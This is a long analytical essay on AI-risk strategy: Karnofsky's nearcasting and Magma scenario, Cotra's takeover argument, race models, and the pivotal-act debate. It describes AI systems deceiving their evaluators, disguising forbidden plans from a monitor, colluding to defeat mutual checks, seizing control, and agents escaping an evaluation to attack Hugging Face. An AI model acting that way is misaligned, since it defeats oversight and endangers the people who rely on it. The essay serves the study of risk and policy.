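A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which fits Cotra's prediction about mini-treachery. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed its proposals. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where such behavior still tended to show. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, but warned that this might not be true of future models.

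Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure. They cite a warning by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where human judgment is unreliable, because people will miss their errors. Detecting a system that is good at deceiving its supervisors is one such task. An automated researcher can't start work on a fault until somebody has noticed it and built a test for it.

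## Nearcasting: planning as if powerful AI arrives soon

Karnofsky used the term "deployment problem" for the question of what an AI company should do when it is a few months from building a system far more powerful than current models, nobody knows whether that system will be safe, and a rival may be about to build one too. Experiments on current models help a company decide what to do with those models, but they don't settle this question. Karnofsky faced the problem as a funder, and had to choose which preparations to pay for without knowing which future would arrive.

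He named two views that pulled his decisions in opposite directions. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is the race itself, and in the "competition" frame, what matters most is who builds powerful AI first. Evidence of how powerful AI is becoming may lead careful developers to take precautions and others to hurry. A funder deciding whether to pay for such evidence would need to know who the leading developers will be, how far apart they are and how hard their systems are to align.

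Karnofsky answered such questions for a world much like today's in his nearcasts, which he began in August 2022. He took the name from nowcasting, as in the election site FiveThirtyEight's "Now-Cast", which projected who would win if people voted that day. That is easier than projecting who will win on the actual date. Karnofsky thought that imagining transformative AI today went a bit far, but that people could usefully imagine it arriving soon, through methods like those AI companies already used.

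One reader objected that nowcasts had earned their reputation through a record of successful forecasts and decent feedback, which nearcasts lack. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, as a more accurate name. The complaint about the word is fair, since Karnofsky was doing scenario planning.

### The Magma scenario

The scenario follows Magma, a fictional AI company Karnofsky borrowed from Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They would use what Cotra called human feedback on diverse tasks, in which one large neural network learns by trial and error to do many kinds of work, such as writing software, playing games and forecasting. Nobody understands much of what happens inside the network. AI already has many commercial uses, but the world economy is not yet growing by more than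 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual rate.

Karnofsky also assumed that Magma could delay deploying a system by 6 to 24 months without a competitor deploying a similar, less safe one in the meantime, either because Magma is well ahead or because its closest competitors are about as careful as it is. Much of the analysis depends on this assumption, because a company with no time to spare could take few of the precautions he went on to recommend.

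### Cotra's argument that the default path leads to takeover

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022), Cotra had asked what would happen if Magma took only the obvious precautions. She assumed that AI companies would race to train the most powerful models they could, and would work hard on everyday safety but make no special effort to prevent a takeover. She also assumed that human feedback on diverse tasks would be enough, at a large scale, to produce models that could do frontier science on their own. Under these assumptions, she thought misaligned AI was more likely than not to take control from humanity.

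Cotra follows a model named Alex. Magma trains it to be good at many tasks and to behave well as far as its evaluators can tell. Alex becomes able to make creative, long-term plans, and Magma encourages this because it makes Alex more useful. Alex also comes to understand its situation, including how Magma trains it and how the people scoring it think. Because those people make mistakes, training pushes Alex to look safe at all times and to deceive them when that raises its score. She called this "playing the training game".

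Magma then deploys many copies of Alex, which produce decades' worth of innovation in months. People keep scoring the results but understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Eventually Alex could achieve more by seizing control than by pleasing its supervisors. Cotra didn't need to say what Alex would want, because control would let it guarantee high scores indefinitely or give it the freedom and resources to pursue some other aim it got from training.

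On this argument, a responsible company might also go ahead anyway, because everyday safety work would probably fix the faults that make a product hard to sell, such as prejudiced speech or a habit of deleting customers' code, but leave the risk of takeover in place. Penalizing Alex for a failed attempt to seize control could teach it to wait for a better opportunity.

The most doubtful step is from incentive to motive, since a system that could score higher by deceiving people won't necessarily learn to deceive them. Karnofsky knew people who expected that AI systems would not naturally play the training game, or that early training would leave them reliably aligned. He thought this unlikely. But if they were right, developers could find and remove faults by ordinary testing, and he thought the outlook would be good almost regardless of anything else.

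Cotra assumed racing and minimal safety effort to show what would happen without further measures, so that people could discuss which measures would help. She did not claim that these assumptions were true, though she did expect that if enormously powerful AI was possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build it, and that everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first. But she mainly expected powerful AI to arrive differently than in her story, with slower progress, more specialized models and continuous training, and no clear line between using one model and training the next. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, and thought that if it came that soon, it was more likely to arrive in roughly the way Alex did.

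### What Magma should do, and in what order

Karnofsky described two risks for Magma. Action risk is the chance that Magma causes a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system, and inaction risk is the chance that a less careful developer causes one while Magma holds back. A powerful and safe system could reduce both risks. It could find and patch security holes before a misaligned system exploited them, speed up alignment research, and help governments design ways to monitor each other's AI projects without exposing trade secrets.

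To get such a system, Karnofsky relied heavily on "checks and balances", in which AI systems with different abilities and incentives inspect one another's work. The systems could defeat this arrangement by colluding. For example, a system assigned to criticize a dangerous plan might notice that the plan would put AI in charge, and stay silent because it expected a reward from the new rulers. Magma could make collusion harder by giving its systems different information, or by penalizing some for false alarms and others for missed dangers. Karnofsky considered it a major open question whether collusion would ruin the arrangement.

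His September 2022 essay on the deployment problem added another fictional actor, an international agency called IAIA that tracks AI projects, and divided the work into three phases.

| Phase | Situation | Magma's main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI is both transformative and reliably aligned | Improve alignment; tighten security; make deals with other companies to reduce racing; share evidence about the risks and about which safety methods work |
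| 2 | Magma has such AI, but others may still deploy a dangerous system | Use it for defense; make alignment cheaper and easier for everyone; keep improving its safe systems so that they stay ahead |
| 3 | The risk that anyone deploys misaligned AI is very low | Help prevent people from using AI to seize power; help people become more capable and more concerned for the good of all |

Nearcasting starts to produce advice for the present when it puts the tasks in order. Anyone who steals the file containing a trained model can run it without repeating the training, so Magma needs strong security before it has a model worth stealing. Patching a known hole may be quick, but Karnofsky pointed out that developing a secure operating system could take much longer. A company that waits until transformative AI is a year away might therefore start too late.

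Relationships with governments likewise need to be built early. Karnofsky thought that if ordinary measures failed, governments might have to suppress dangerous AI projects worldwide. He wanted the people asking for this to already know those governments well, because otherwise a government might conclude only that it should deploy the most advanced AI possible before its rivals did. Policy details are also easier to work out in advance, and Magma would need a way to decide which developers are careful before sharing sensitive findings only with them. Most of this would be worth doing even if transformative AI were thirty years away, so it is easier to trust than advice that depends on the details of the scenario.

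Phase 2 includes advice of the less reliable kind, that Magma should keep making its systems more capable so that safe AI stays ahead of unsafe AI. This helps if Magma is as careful as it believes and its systems really are aligned, but otherwise it makes the danger worse. Karnofsky assumed that Magma was a good actor in fact as well as in intention, which he admitted was rosy. A funder still has to choose between caution and competition, because the scenario leaves out the cases in which helping the leading company would be a mistake.

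### Benefits and reservations

Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting, but called them all speculative. A nearcast gives people a starting point for asking how the real future is likely to differ and whether the differences change the advice. It also focuses on the cases where preparation is worth most, because if transformative AI comes soon, there will be little time to react and few people will have thought about it. And if people repeat the exercise every few years, they can see which of their conclusions change. He didn't think this was a good way to learn from experience, but there were few others.

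Karnofsky's main reservation was that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He expected nearcasts to be far less trustworthy than good work in the natural sciences, and he expected any particular one to look silly in some respects afterward. He still thought they were worth attempting, partly because so few people had tried. Some broad predictions are easier than narrow ones. For example, scientists can say that the world will warm over several decades, but not whether it will rain on a given day next month. Karnofsky also trusted predictions of what a technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions of who will adopt it, which is one reason self-driving cars are hard to forecast.

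Another risk is that people who spend long enough thinking about a bad scenario may begin to accept it. One alignment researcher gave a conference talk, drawing heavily on Karnofsky's analysis, about how a company in Magma's position should align its systems, and later regretted the tone. The researcher put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% if companies followed the plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and called it totally unacceptable for companies to impose that risk on the world. The number had come to seem low to the researcher after many arguments with people whose estimates were much higher. In the talk, the researcher had also treated avoiding such a situation as someone else's job, which is easy to do when the plan starts by assuming the situation.

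### The reply by Lifland and Charlotte

The forecaster Eli Lifland and his co-author Charlotte published a long reply to Karnofsky's account of how Magma might align its AI. They accepted the scenario for the sake of argument, though they thought its 6 to 24 months of spare time might be unlikely. Companies may be able to wait more than two years if they can cooperate, but otherwise they may steal each other's work and leave less than six months.

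They also questioned whether the company that invests most in safety should be the one to deploy its system. Alignment depends partly on luck, since a company may bet on a line of research that fails. In their toy model, a company that puts a third more resources into alignment than its rival still has a 30% chance of concluding, after testing its own system, that the future would go better with the rival's. They therefore wanted companies to agree in advance to deploy the best-aligned system, whoever built it. Such an agreement would make Magma's lead less important.

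Their most detailed objection concerned deception. Karnofsky had argued that even a small increase in the odds of catching deception could make it much less rewarding, and that larger penalties could make up for the cases supervisors miss. Lifland and Charlotte replied that supervisors would need to know how much they were missing, and gave the example of supervisors who believe they catch half of some kind of deception but catch only 5%.

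Heavy penalties for deception work only if supervisors rarely accuse a system wrongly, which requires them to understand it well already. Suppose, for example, that a system earns 1 point for honest work and 2 for deception that nobody notices. If supervisors catch half the deception and deduct 1 point each time instead of awarding 2, honest work earns more on average. If they catch only 5%, the same penalty leaves deception with an average of 1.85 points, and they would need a penalty above 18 to deter it. But if they also mistook a tenth of the honest work for deception, a penalty that large would make honest work lose points on average.

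Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and Charlotte gave it 56%. Lifland's figure included 10% for unforeseen theoretical insights and 5% for makeshift methods that turn out to work. Charlotte was more open to the possibility that the problem is easy. She gave a 10% to 60% chance that AI would follow its operators' intentions without months of special work.

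They then wanted to estimate the effect of doubling the work on AI risk, but found it easier to imagine losing half of the people doing it, weighted by talent. Lifland estimated that this loss would reduce the chance of success by 3% in relative terms, from 25% to 24.25%. Charlotte estimated a relative reduction of 0.4%, or about a fifth of a percentage point.

These small changes can still matter a great deal. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a change of three quarters of a percentage point in its probability would be equivalent to about 60 million lives at today's population. But the estimates are discouraging for anyone hoping to use nearcasting to choose between grants. If losing half the field makes so little difference, the difference between two good grants must be far smaller. Nobody can estimate it from a scenario in which two co-authors disagree about the effect of the whole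 field by a factor of seven. Lifland thought that much of the variation came from how hard alignment is, which people can't control. He and Charlotte had agreed on the company, the date and the training method, so those can't explain why their odds of success differed so much.

The estimates are less informative about whether companies' behavior matters. Lifland's figure was for a Magma that is fairly careful and has at least six months to spare, and he said he might be significantly more pessimistic about a company without those advantages. Tests and shared standards are meant to make companies more careful and give them more time. The nearcast assumes the company already has both, so the low estimates for extra effort are weak evidence against such policies.

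### How the assumptions look in late 2026

Four years later, the assumption about training has held up well. Companies still build their strongest models from neural networks that learn by trial and error. People can see somewhat more of what these models are doing than Karnofsky assumed, because the models now write out reasoning that monitors can read, though that reasoning may not stay informative.

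In Cotra's story, Magma keeps Alex on its own servers until it decides to deploy it. That separation between laboratory and outside world has held up badly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated, and according to a summary posted by Cotra, the agents had developed a "universal cheat". In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

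The incident fits the part of Cotra's argument in which a system comes to care about how people score it and ignores what they intended. It doesn't confirm the rest of her argument. The agents weren't trying to take control of the world, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, so they hardly resembled a patient system that waits until it can't fail. The incident is more worrying for Karnofsky's checks and balances, which depend partly on keeping AI systems from coordinating. Nobody had assigned these agents to watch each other, so they didn't betray a supervisory role, but a developer had failed to keep them apart.

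The assumption that a leading company can delay has had only a weak test. OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing some of the training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, August 2026). In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Both decisions show that a company can hold back in a competitive market. But two weeks is much shorter than the six months Karnofsky took as his minimum, and it's too early to say how long the release will be delayed.

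Karnofsky's scenario also requires leaders who can tell that transformative AI is about a year away. METR's time-horizon tests can no longer reliably measure the strongest models, so a company in Magma's position might not know that transformative AI was that close.

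## Cautious and incautious developers: the minefield argument

Karnofsky's fictional company Magma had at least six months before a less careful rival could catch up. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) took up the harder case of developers who can't count on having that time. He compared them to people racing through a minefield, where anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger all the racers.

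### The argument

The argument depends on four premises. Transformative AI has to be possible fairly soon, since otherwise there would be time to agree on rules. It has to carry a real risk of misalignment, or haste would be much less dangerous. The signs of danger have to be ambiguous, because hardly anyone would want to deploy a system that was obviously going to kill them. And some developers have to be willing to race ahead anyway, for money or power.

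Karnofsky called companies and governments "cautious" if they take misalignment risk very seriously and "incautious" if they don't. He hoped that at any given time the cautious ones would together be strong enough to contain the others, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping the AI they deploy from causing a catastrophe. He thought this might well require powerful AI, and if every cautious developer gave up building it, the incautious ones would probably end up with the stronger systems. Cautious developers therefore have to move fast enough that nobody can overpower them, but slowly enough that they don't cause a catastrophe themselves.

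He listed six things cautious actors could do, most of which he had already recommended for Magma, and doubted that commercial incentives would produce enough of any of them:

- **Alignment:** make AI systems safer than they need to be to sell.
- **Threat assessment:** measure how dangerous AI systems are and show other people the results, for example by deliberately training a model to display a dangerous pattern of behavior.
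- **Avoiding races:** make deals with competitors, or even merge with them, within the limits of antitrust law.
- **Selective information sharing:** spread safety techniques widely while protecting trained models from hackers, including those who work for governments.
- **Global monitoring:** help governments find dangerous projects and stop them, much as the United States watches for signs that other countries are building nuclear weapons.
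- **Defensive deployment:** put safe AI to work quickly, so that a misaligned system has to compete with equally capable safe ones for money and allies.

He also wanted companies to practice early, for example by deciding case by case which research to publish and by appointing boards able to put safety ahead of profit. Shareholders might sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a lucrative product, even one that endangered the world. He expected the situation to be nerve-wracking even if safe AI took only about 10% more effort than dangerous AI, because many developers might skip the extra work.

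### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument leads to shared rules. Suppose a cautious developer and an incautious one are both building powerful AI, and whichever deploys it first decides the outcome for everyone. The cautious developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the incautious developer's has a 30% chance. If the cautious developer hurries, its rival still has a 20% chance of deploying first, so the total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%.

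| What the cautious developer does | Its own risk | Rival's risk | Chance that the rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurries | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Slows down alone | 1% | 30% | 50% | 15.5% |
| Slows down under a standard that makes the rival safer too | 1% | 5% | 50% | 3% |

A cautious developer that slows down alone makes its own system five times safer but the world more dangerous. A shared standard, which might begin as voluntary testing and later become law, removes this conflict. The cautious developer can then take its time, because losing the race is no longer so bad.

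The case against slowing down alone depends on the probabilities assumed. If slowing down raised the rival's chance of being first to only 30%, for example, the total risk would be slightly lower than if the cautious developer had hurried.

The example depends even more on the assumption that whoever deploys first can prevent the other from doing any harm afterward. If the cautious developer can't do that, and its rival eventually deploys too, the world faces both risks. Assuming they are independent, the combined risk is 33.5% if the cautious developer hurries and 30.7% if it takes its time, so hurrying increases the risk. A company that uses the minefield argument to justify speed therefore has to explain how being first would help it stop the others. It would need governments for some of the measures on Karnofsky's list, such as global monitoring.

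### Who decides which developers are cautious

Karnofsky classified developers by how seriously they take the risk, but a company that takes it seriously can still build a dangerous system, and almost any company can call itself careful. In theory, he wrote, a developer should deploy its AI if waiting is riskier than deploying. To judge this, it has to estimate how safe its own system is and how dangerous and imminent other developers' systems are. He conceded that developers could easily be biased toward thinking their own systems were safer and that they should deploy them.

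In the example, the advice reverses if the cautious developer has underestimated its own risk by a factor of 2.4. If its hurried system has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk from hurrying is 15.6%, and slowing down becomes marginally better. An error of that size is small given how widely informed people's estimates of the danger differ.

Two developers can also each believe they are the cautious one. Karnofsky described two companies that would both love to move slowly but hurry because each fears the other will get there first and be less careful. Under the minefield argument, both companies should race, even though neither wants to.

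### How careful teams can end up racing

Karnofsky's two companies have a formal precedent in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race where no team is reckless by temperament.

In the model, each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

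Suppose there are *n* teams, none of which knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain per unit of safety cut, *se*/μ, equals the loss, 1/*n*. Each therefore settles on *s* = μ/(*en*), or on complete safety if that value is 1 or more.

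With maximum enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, which fits Karnofsky's advice to avoid races.

Their most surprising result is that if the two hostile teams each learn their own skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate. The teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. Publishing the results of capability tests could therefore increase the danger, since competitors may learn from them how far behind they are. But the model assumes the teams already know how dangerous AI is, so it leaves out the main benefit of such tests, which is that people find this out.

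### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) on the same day as Karnofsky's essay. She questioned whether AI developers were in an arms race at all, and thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly. They considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others to stop, she argued, but had spent years trying to make superhuman AI safe, which was at least as ambitious. She used "slowing down" to mean anything from reducing general funding for AI to halting particular kinds of work until people were confident that the work was safe.

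In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building weapons, whatever the other side does. Grace showed how this changes if building might destroy everyone. In her example, each side has 10 units to lose, and building uses up 1. A side that builds alone can take everything the other has, but if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. If your rival builds, you can expect to lose 6 units by building and 10 by abstaining. If your rival abstains, you can expect to lose 1 by building and nothing by abstaining. You therefore do best by doing whatever your rival does, and two sides that trust each other to abstain have no reason to build.

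That trust may not exist, so Grace also considered a rival who is certain to race. She made a spreadsheet model in which developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one version, the rival puts no effort into safety, and unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. You have an even chance of winning if you also put no effort into safety, and no chance if you put all of it there. Half of your safety work also benefits your rival. You still do best by putting all your effort into safety and letting your rival win, because making the rival's AI half as safe as it could be is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system of your own.

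Slowing down can also be safer in the worked example. If the cautious developer slows down and publishes research that halves its rival's risk from 30% to 15%, the total risk is 8%, less than the 10% from hurrying, without anyone imposing a rule. But an incautious rival might ignore the research, and Grace had simply assumed that half of it would be useful to the other side. She said her models probably weren't very good, and claimed only that the choice between going faster and slower was far from obvious.

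She cited examples from other fields as evidence that people can hold a technology back. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have also avoided genetically modifying humans, to her knowledge without an explicit agreement. These examples count against the idea that any valuable technology is inevitable. But few of her examples offered a single developer as much money or power as transformative AI might.

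Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would achieve a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this. She thought even a year's delay could be valuable, because research would continue and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. She also took seriously the possibility that developers should save any slowdown for later, when more advanced models would make safety research more productive. She tentatively concluded that some effort to slow AI in the near term was probably a good idea.

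Grace and Karnofsky both wanted developers to make agreements that would let them be careful. They disagreed about what a careful developer should do without such an agreement, and the answer depends largely on how its rivals would respond if it slowed down.

### Karnofsky's later view of the race

In July 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the race was not mainly a coordination problem, because too many developers had no wish to slow down. Some didn't believe in the risks, and some perhaps didn't care. He said that someone who tries to kill the tigers attacking them in the wilderness hasn't defected in a prisoner's dilemma. If Anthropic dropped out, he expected its competitors to be delighted, since they could recruit more easily and would have a better chance of winning. Even if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, he thought progress would slow only slightly.

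Karnofsky's interviewer suggested that the older picture had been more accurate around 2019 to 2021, when there were fewer leading companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, but he doubted that safety-minded people withdrawing would have made a huge difference even then, and he thought the field would have done little with the extra time. He also said he would be very surprised if many developers secretly wished to slow down. He based this partly on what people at the leading companies said in private, which outsiders can't check.

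In February 2026 he defended Anthropic's decision to drop what many people had taken as a promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. He argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He had never wanted such policies to make responsible companies slow down while others continued, and the early proposals had included an escape clause for that situation. But he acknowledged that the competitive environment could change, and that a pause by one company might someday be the best way to raise the alarm.

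He doubted that it would work yet, because a company can spend a long time in a "grey zone" where it can't make a good case that the risk is low or convince the world that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This supports his 2022 premise that the signs would be ambiguous, although he was writing about AI systems that hide their aims, and this case concerned misuse by people.

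If Karnofsky is right about the other developers, careful ones have a stronger reason to keep competing, but the minefield argument becomes harder to turn into shared rules. Two companies that want to slow down can agree to do so, but their agreement won't restrain a third that doesn't want to. In the worked example, the total risk falls to 3% only if the incautious developer follows the standard, and someone would probably have to force it to. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy playing an important role. By 2026, he thought governments lacked the political will to slow AI down as much as necessary.

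Karnofsky therefore put more weight on safety measures easy enough for competitors to adopt voluntarily. If such measures cut the incautious developer's risk from 30% to 25% while the cautious one kept hurrying, the total would fall from 10% to 9%, which is worthwhile but still far from 3%. This approach, like Grace's spreadsheet, relies on rivals using the cautious developer's safety work. He thinks a company can influence rivals much more if it has the most powerful or most popular models, whereas in Grace's example the cautious developer does the most good by giving up the race.

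## Why moderates rejected pivotal acts

The minefield argument favors speed only if the first developer to build powerful AI can then keep everyone else from causing a catastrophe. The most direct way would be to use the AI to shut down the other projects. Yudkowsky called such a step a pivotal act and thought survival depended on one. The moderates wanted the same protection but thought a company planning such an act would make the world more dangerous. They also had to say what should happen if gentler measures failed, and Karnofsky's answer included using force.

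### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin*, a pivotal act is a very large task, done with powerful AI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI, by sending molecular machines to find them. He said he didn't advocate this. He used it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be, because he expected every realistic example to remain politically unmentionable.

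Yudkowsky argued that when one group builds powerful AI and makes it safe, nobody else's AI becomes any safer. Chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expected that within two years of the first group being able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. If the strongest groups all held back, they would only delay the problem until weaker ones caught up. He saw little sign that they would hold back, since some of the large laboratories were run by people who openly scorned talk of AGI safety. He also thought it wouldn't help to build only a weak, harmless system. A sponge is harmless too, he wrote, but it won't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that the first group has to act while it has few rivals.

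Yudkowsky also denied that there was any "pivotal weak act", meaning an action that would stop every other AI project but that an AI could take while still too weak to be dangerous. If such an act existed, he thought, people could probably do it already. They can't, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. He concluded that the AI would have to think of something its operators couldn't, and that they wouldn't be able to check its plan by working out all its consequences. He compared such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers actively control it. On this view, the first AI capable of solving the problem would also be capable of killing everyone, which is a large part of why he thought alignment had to work on the first critical try.

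Yudkowsky's inference that a weak AI would be useless is open to doubt. An AI with only the abilities of a skilled person might still do that person's work a million times over at low cost. For example, people already know how to find security holes in software, but there aren't enough experts to find most of them. Cheap AI labor could make the world's computers much harder for a dangerous system to break into. This wouldn't stop a determined rival from building such a system, so part of Yudkowsky's argument holds, but there may be a lot of useful work for AI systems that are too weak to destroy the world's GPUs.

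### Christiano's alternatives

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called the whole notion of a pivotal act misguided. He thought safe AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, if safe systems have already made the easy profits and closed the easy security holes, an unaligned AI that arrives later will have less to exploit. None of these efforts has to be decisive on its own. He thought the search for one decisive act had given people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI companies should do.

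*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between the two men. It proposes the term "AI defense system", which doesn't specify what form the defense would take. The defense would still require aligned AI capable enough to be part of it.

Christiano also objected to how much power a pivotal act would require. A company able to take away everyone's powerful computers could impose any other terms it liked, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond, and how toxic such a plan was. Preferring this route to ordinary policy work would require extreme confidence that the policy work would fail, and Christiano didn't think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to justify that confidence.

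He agreed that it would be historically unusual for governments to restrict computing power, but thought the chance of it was much higher than the overall chance of survival Yudkowsky gave. As a hypothetical example, if a pivotal act has a 1% chance of going well because the AI carrying it out will almost certainly be misaligned, a political solution with a 5% chance looks better. Yudkowsky could reply that politics can only delay AI and that somebody still has to solve alignment. If the delay gives researchers a one-in-five chance of solving it, the political route also has only a 1% chance of success. The comparison therefore depends on whether governments would try to hold AI back and how long they could do so.

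Christiano replied to the question of checking an AI's plans by saying that in almost every field of research, verifying an idea is much easier than coming up with it. That answer is good for a new alignment technique, which people can test, but weaker for a plan to disable other countries' computers, because the result depends heavily on how those countries react. Christiano would presumably not want a plan of the second kind at all.

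He didn't claim that his alternatives would be enough. In the same reply, he wrote that a policy of not building powerful AI would require a kind of international cooperation that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and countries had much less reason to cheat.

### Critch's argument about intentions

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. He imagined a company that intends to shut down its rivals by force, perhaps by hacking into their systems, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, or threatening them until they give up. It would have to hire people who could tolerate treating the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its employees would start to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan.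 If the company got a powerful system, its employees would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Employees who left would also tell competitors about the plan. Those competitors would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would take more risks to build a powerful system first. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, hostile teams take fewer precautions, and teams have good reason to be hostile if they expect the winner to destroy their computers.

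Critch had heard the case for forcible shutdown from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He accepted their premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that the first company to build AGI must therefore stop the others itself. He argued that before it has AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He was relieved that the successful AI companies he spoke to weren't convinced by the case for force either.

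Andrew Critch thought somebody should develop devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, for use if an AI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country built AGI unsafely. He objected only to AI companies planning this. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes an "AI immune system" made up of much better internet security and a network of such devices. Critch called it a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each built a part of it. He considered the process safer because it would change the world piece by piece and alarm fewer people.

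Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how the world dictatorship running the devices would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that vague plans only sound gentler. This is a fair criticism of Critch's example, because Critch had set the details aside, and a network that can destroy computers in any country needs either every country's consent or a way to do without it. But Yudkowsky's questions don't address how planning to use force affects a company and its rivals.

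A commenter on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* pointed out that a cautious step can cause no harm itself and still lead to a worse outcome. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, American regulators prevented any harm from faulty tests by banning tests, and the lack of testing did much more harm. The commenter argued that careful AI projects would already be slower than careless ones, so extra steps could leave them too little time to prevent a disaster. The commenter added that treating pivotal acts as villainous would mean nobody had thought them through properly if one turned out to be necessary.

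The last point is a good reason to discuss pivotal acts openly, but it doesn't show that a company should plan one. Critch had criticized intending a pivotal act rather than discussing one, though he wanted people to stop joking about such plans because outsiders might take the jokes seriously.

Much of this comes from a disagreement about whether many small improvements can add up to safety. In a discussion of *Pivotal acts means something specific*, one commenter argued that heroic firefighters might occasionally save a nuclear power plant, but that most of its safety comes from layers of precautions that stop one failure from causing the next. Another replied that AGI is too unlike past events for rules of thumb about complex systems to be much use, and that it will destroy the world unless someone deliberately does something major. Both can point to real cases, but nuclear engineers could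 learn from earlier accidents, while Yudkowsky's argument is about a first accident that would kill everyone.

### Karnofsky's drastic measures

In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that he didn't want to be stuck with a "pivotal acts" frame, because he saw other ways for things to go well. For example, AI might become good enough at patching security holes to contain even extremely capable systems, or a decisive demonstration of danger might persuade policymakers to regulate. He added that the regulation could be very aggressive if some government or coalition had a lead in AI that it could use to stop everyone else.

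His September 2022 essay on the deployment problem had already described such a case under the heading "drastic measures". Magma or the international agency IAIA might conclude that someone was about to deploy dangerous AI and that milder measures couldn't prevent it. The agency might then recommend, or order if it had the power, that governments suppress such projects worldwide by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention. Magma could argue for this too, though with less influence. If it had safe and powerful AI, it could also help governments with surveillance, weapons or persuasion.

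Karnofsky could imagine the company and the agency supporting, as a last resort, the deployment of an AI system that had a real chance of causing a catastrophe if others were about to deploy something even more dangerous. He wanted a high bar for this because of developers' bias toward acting first.

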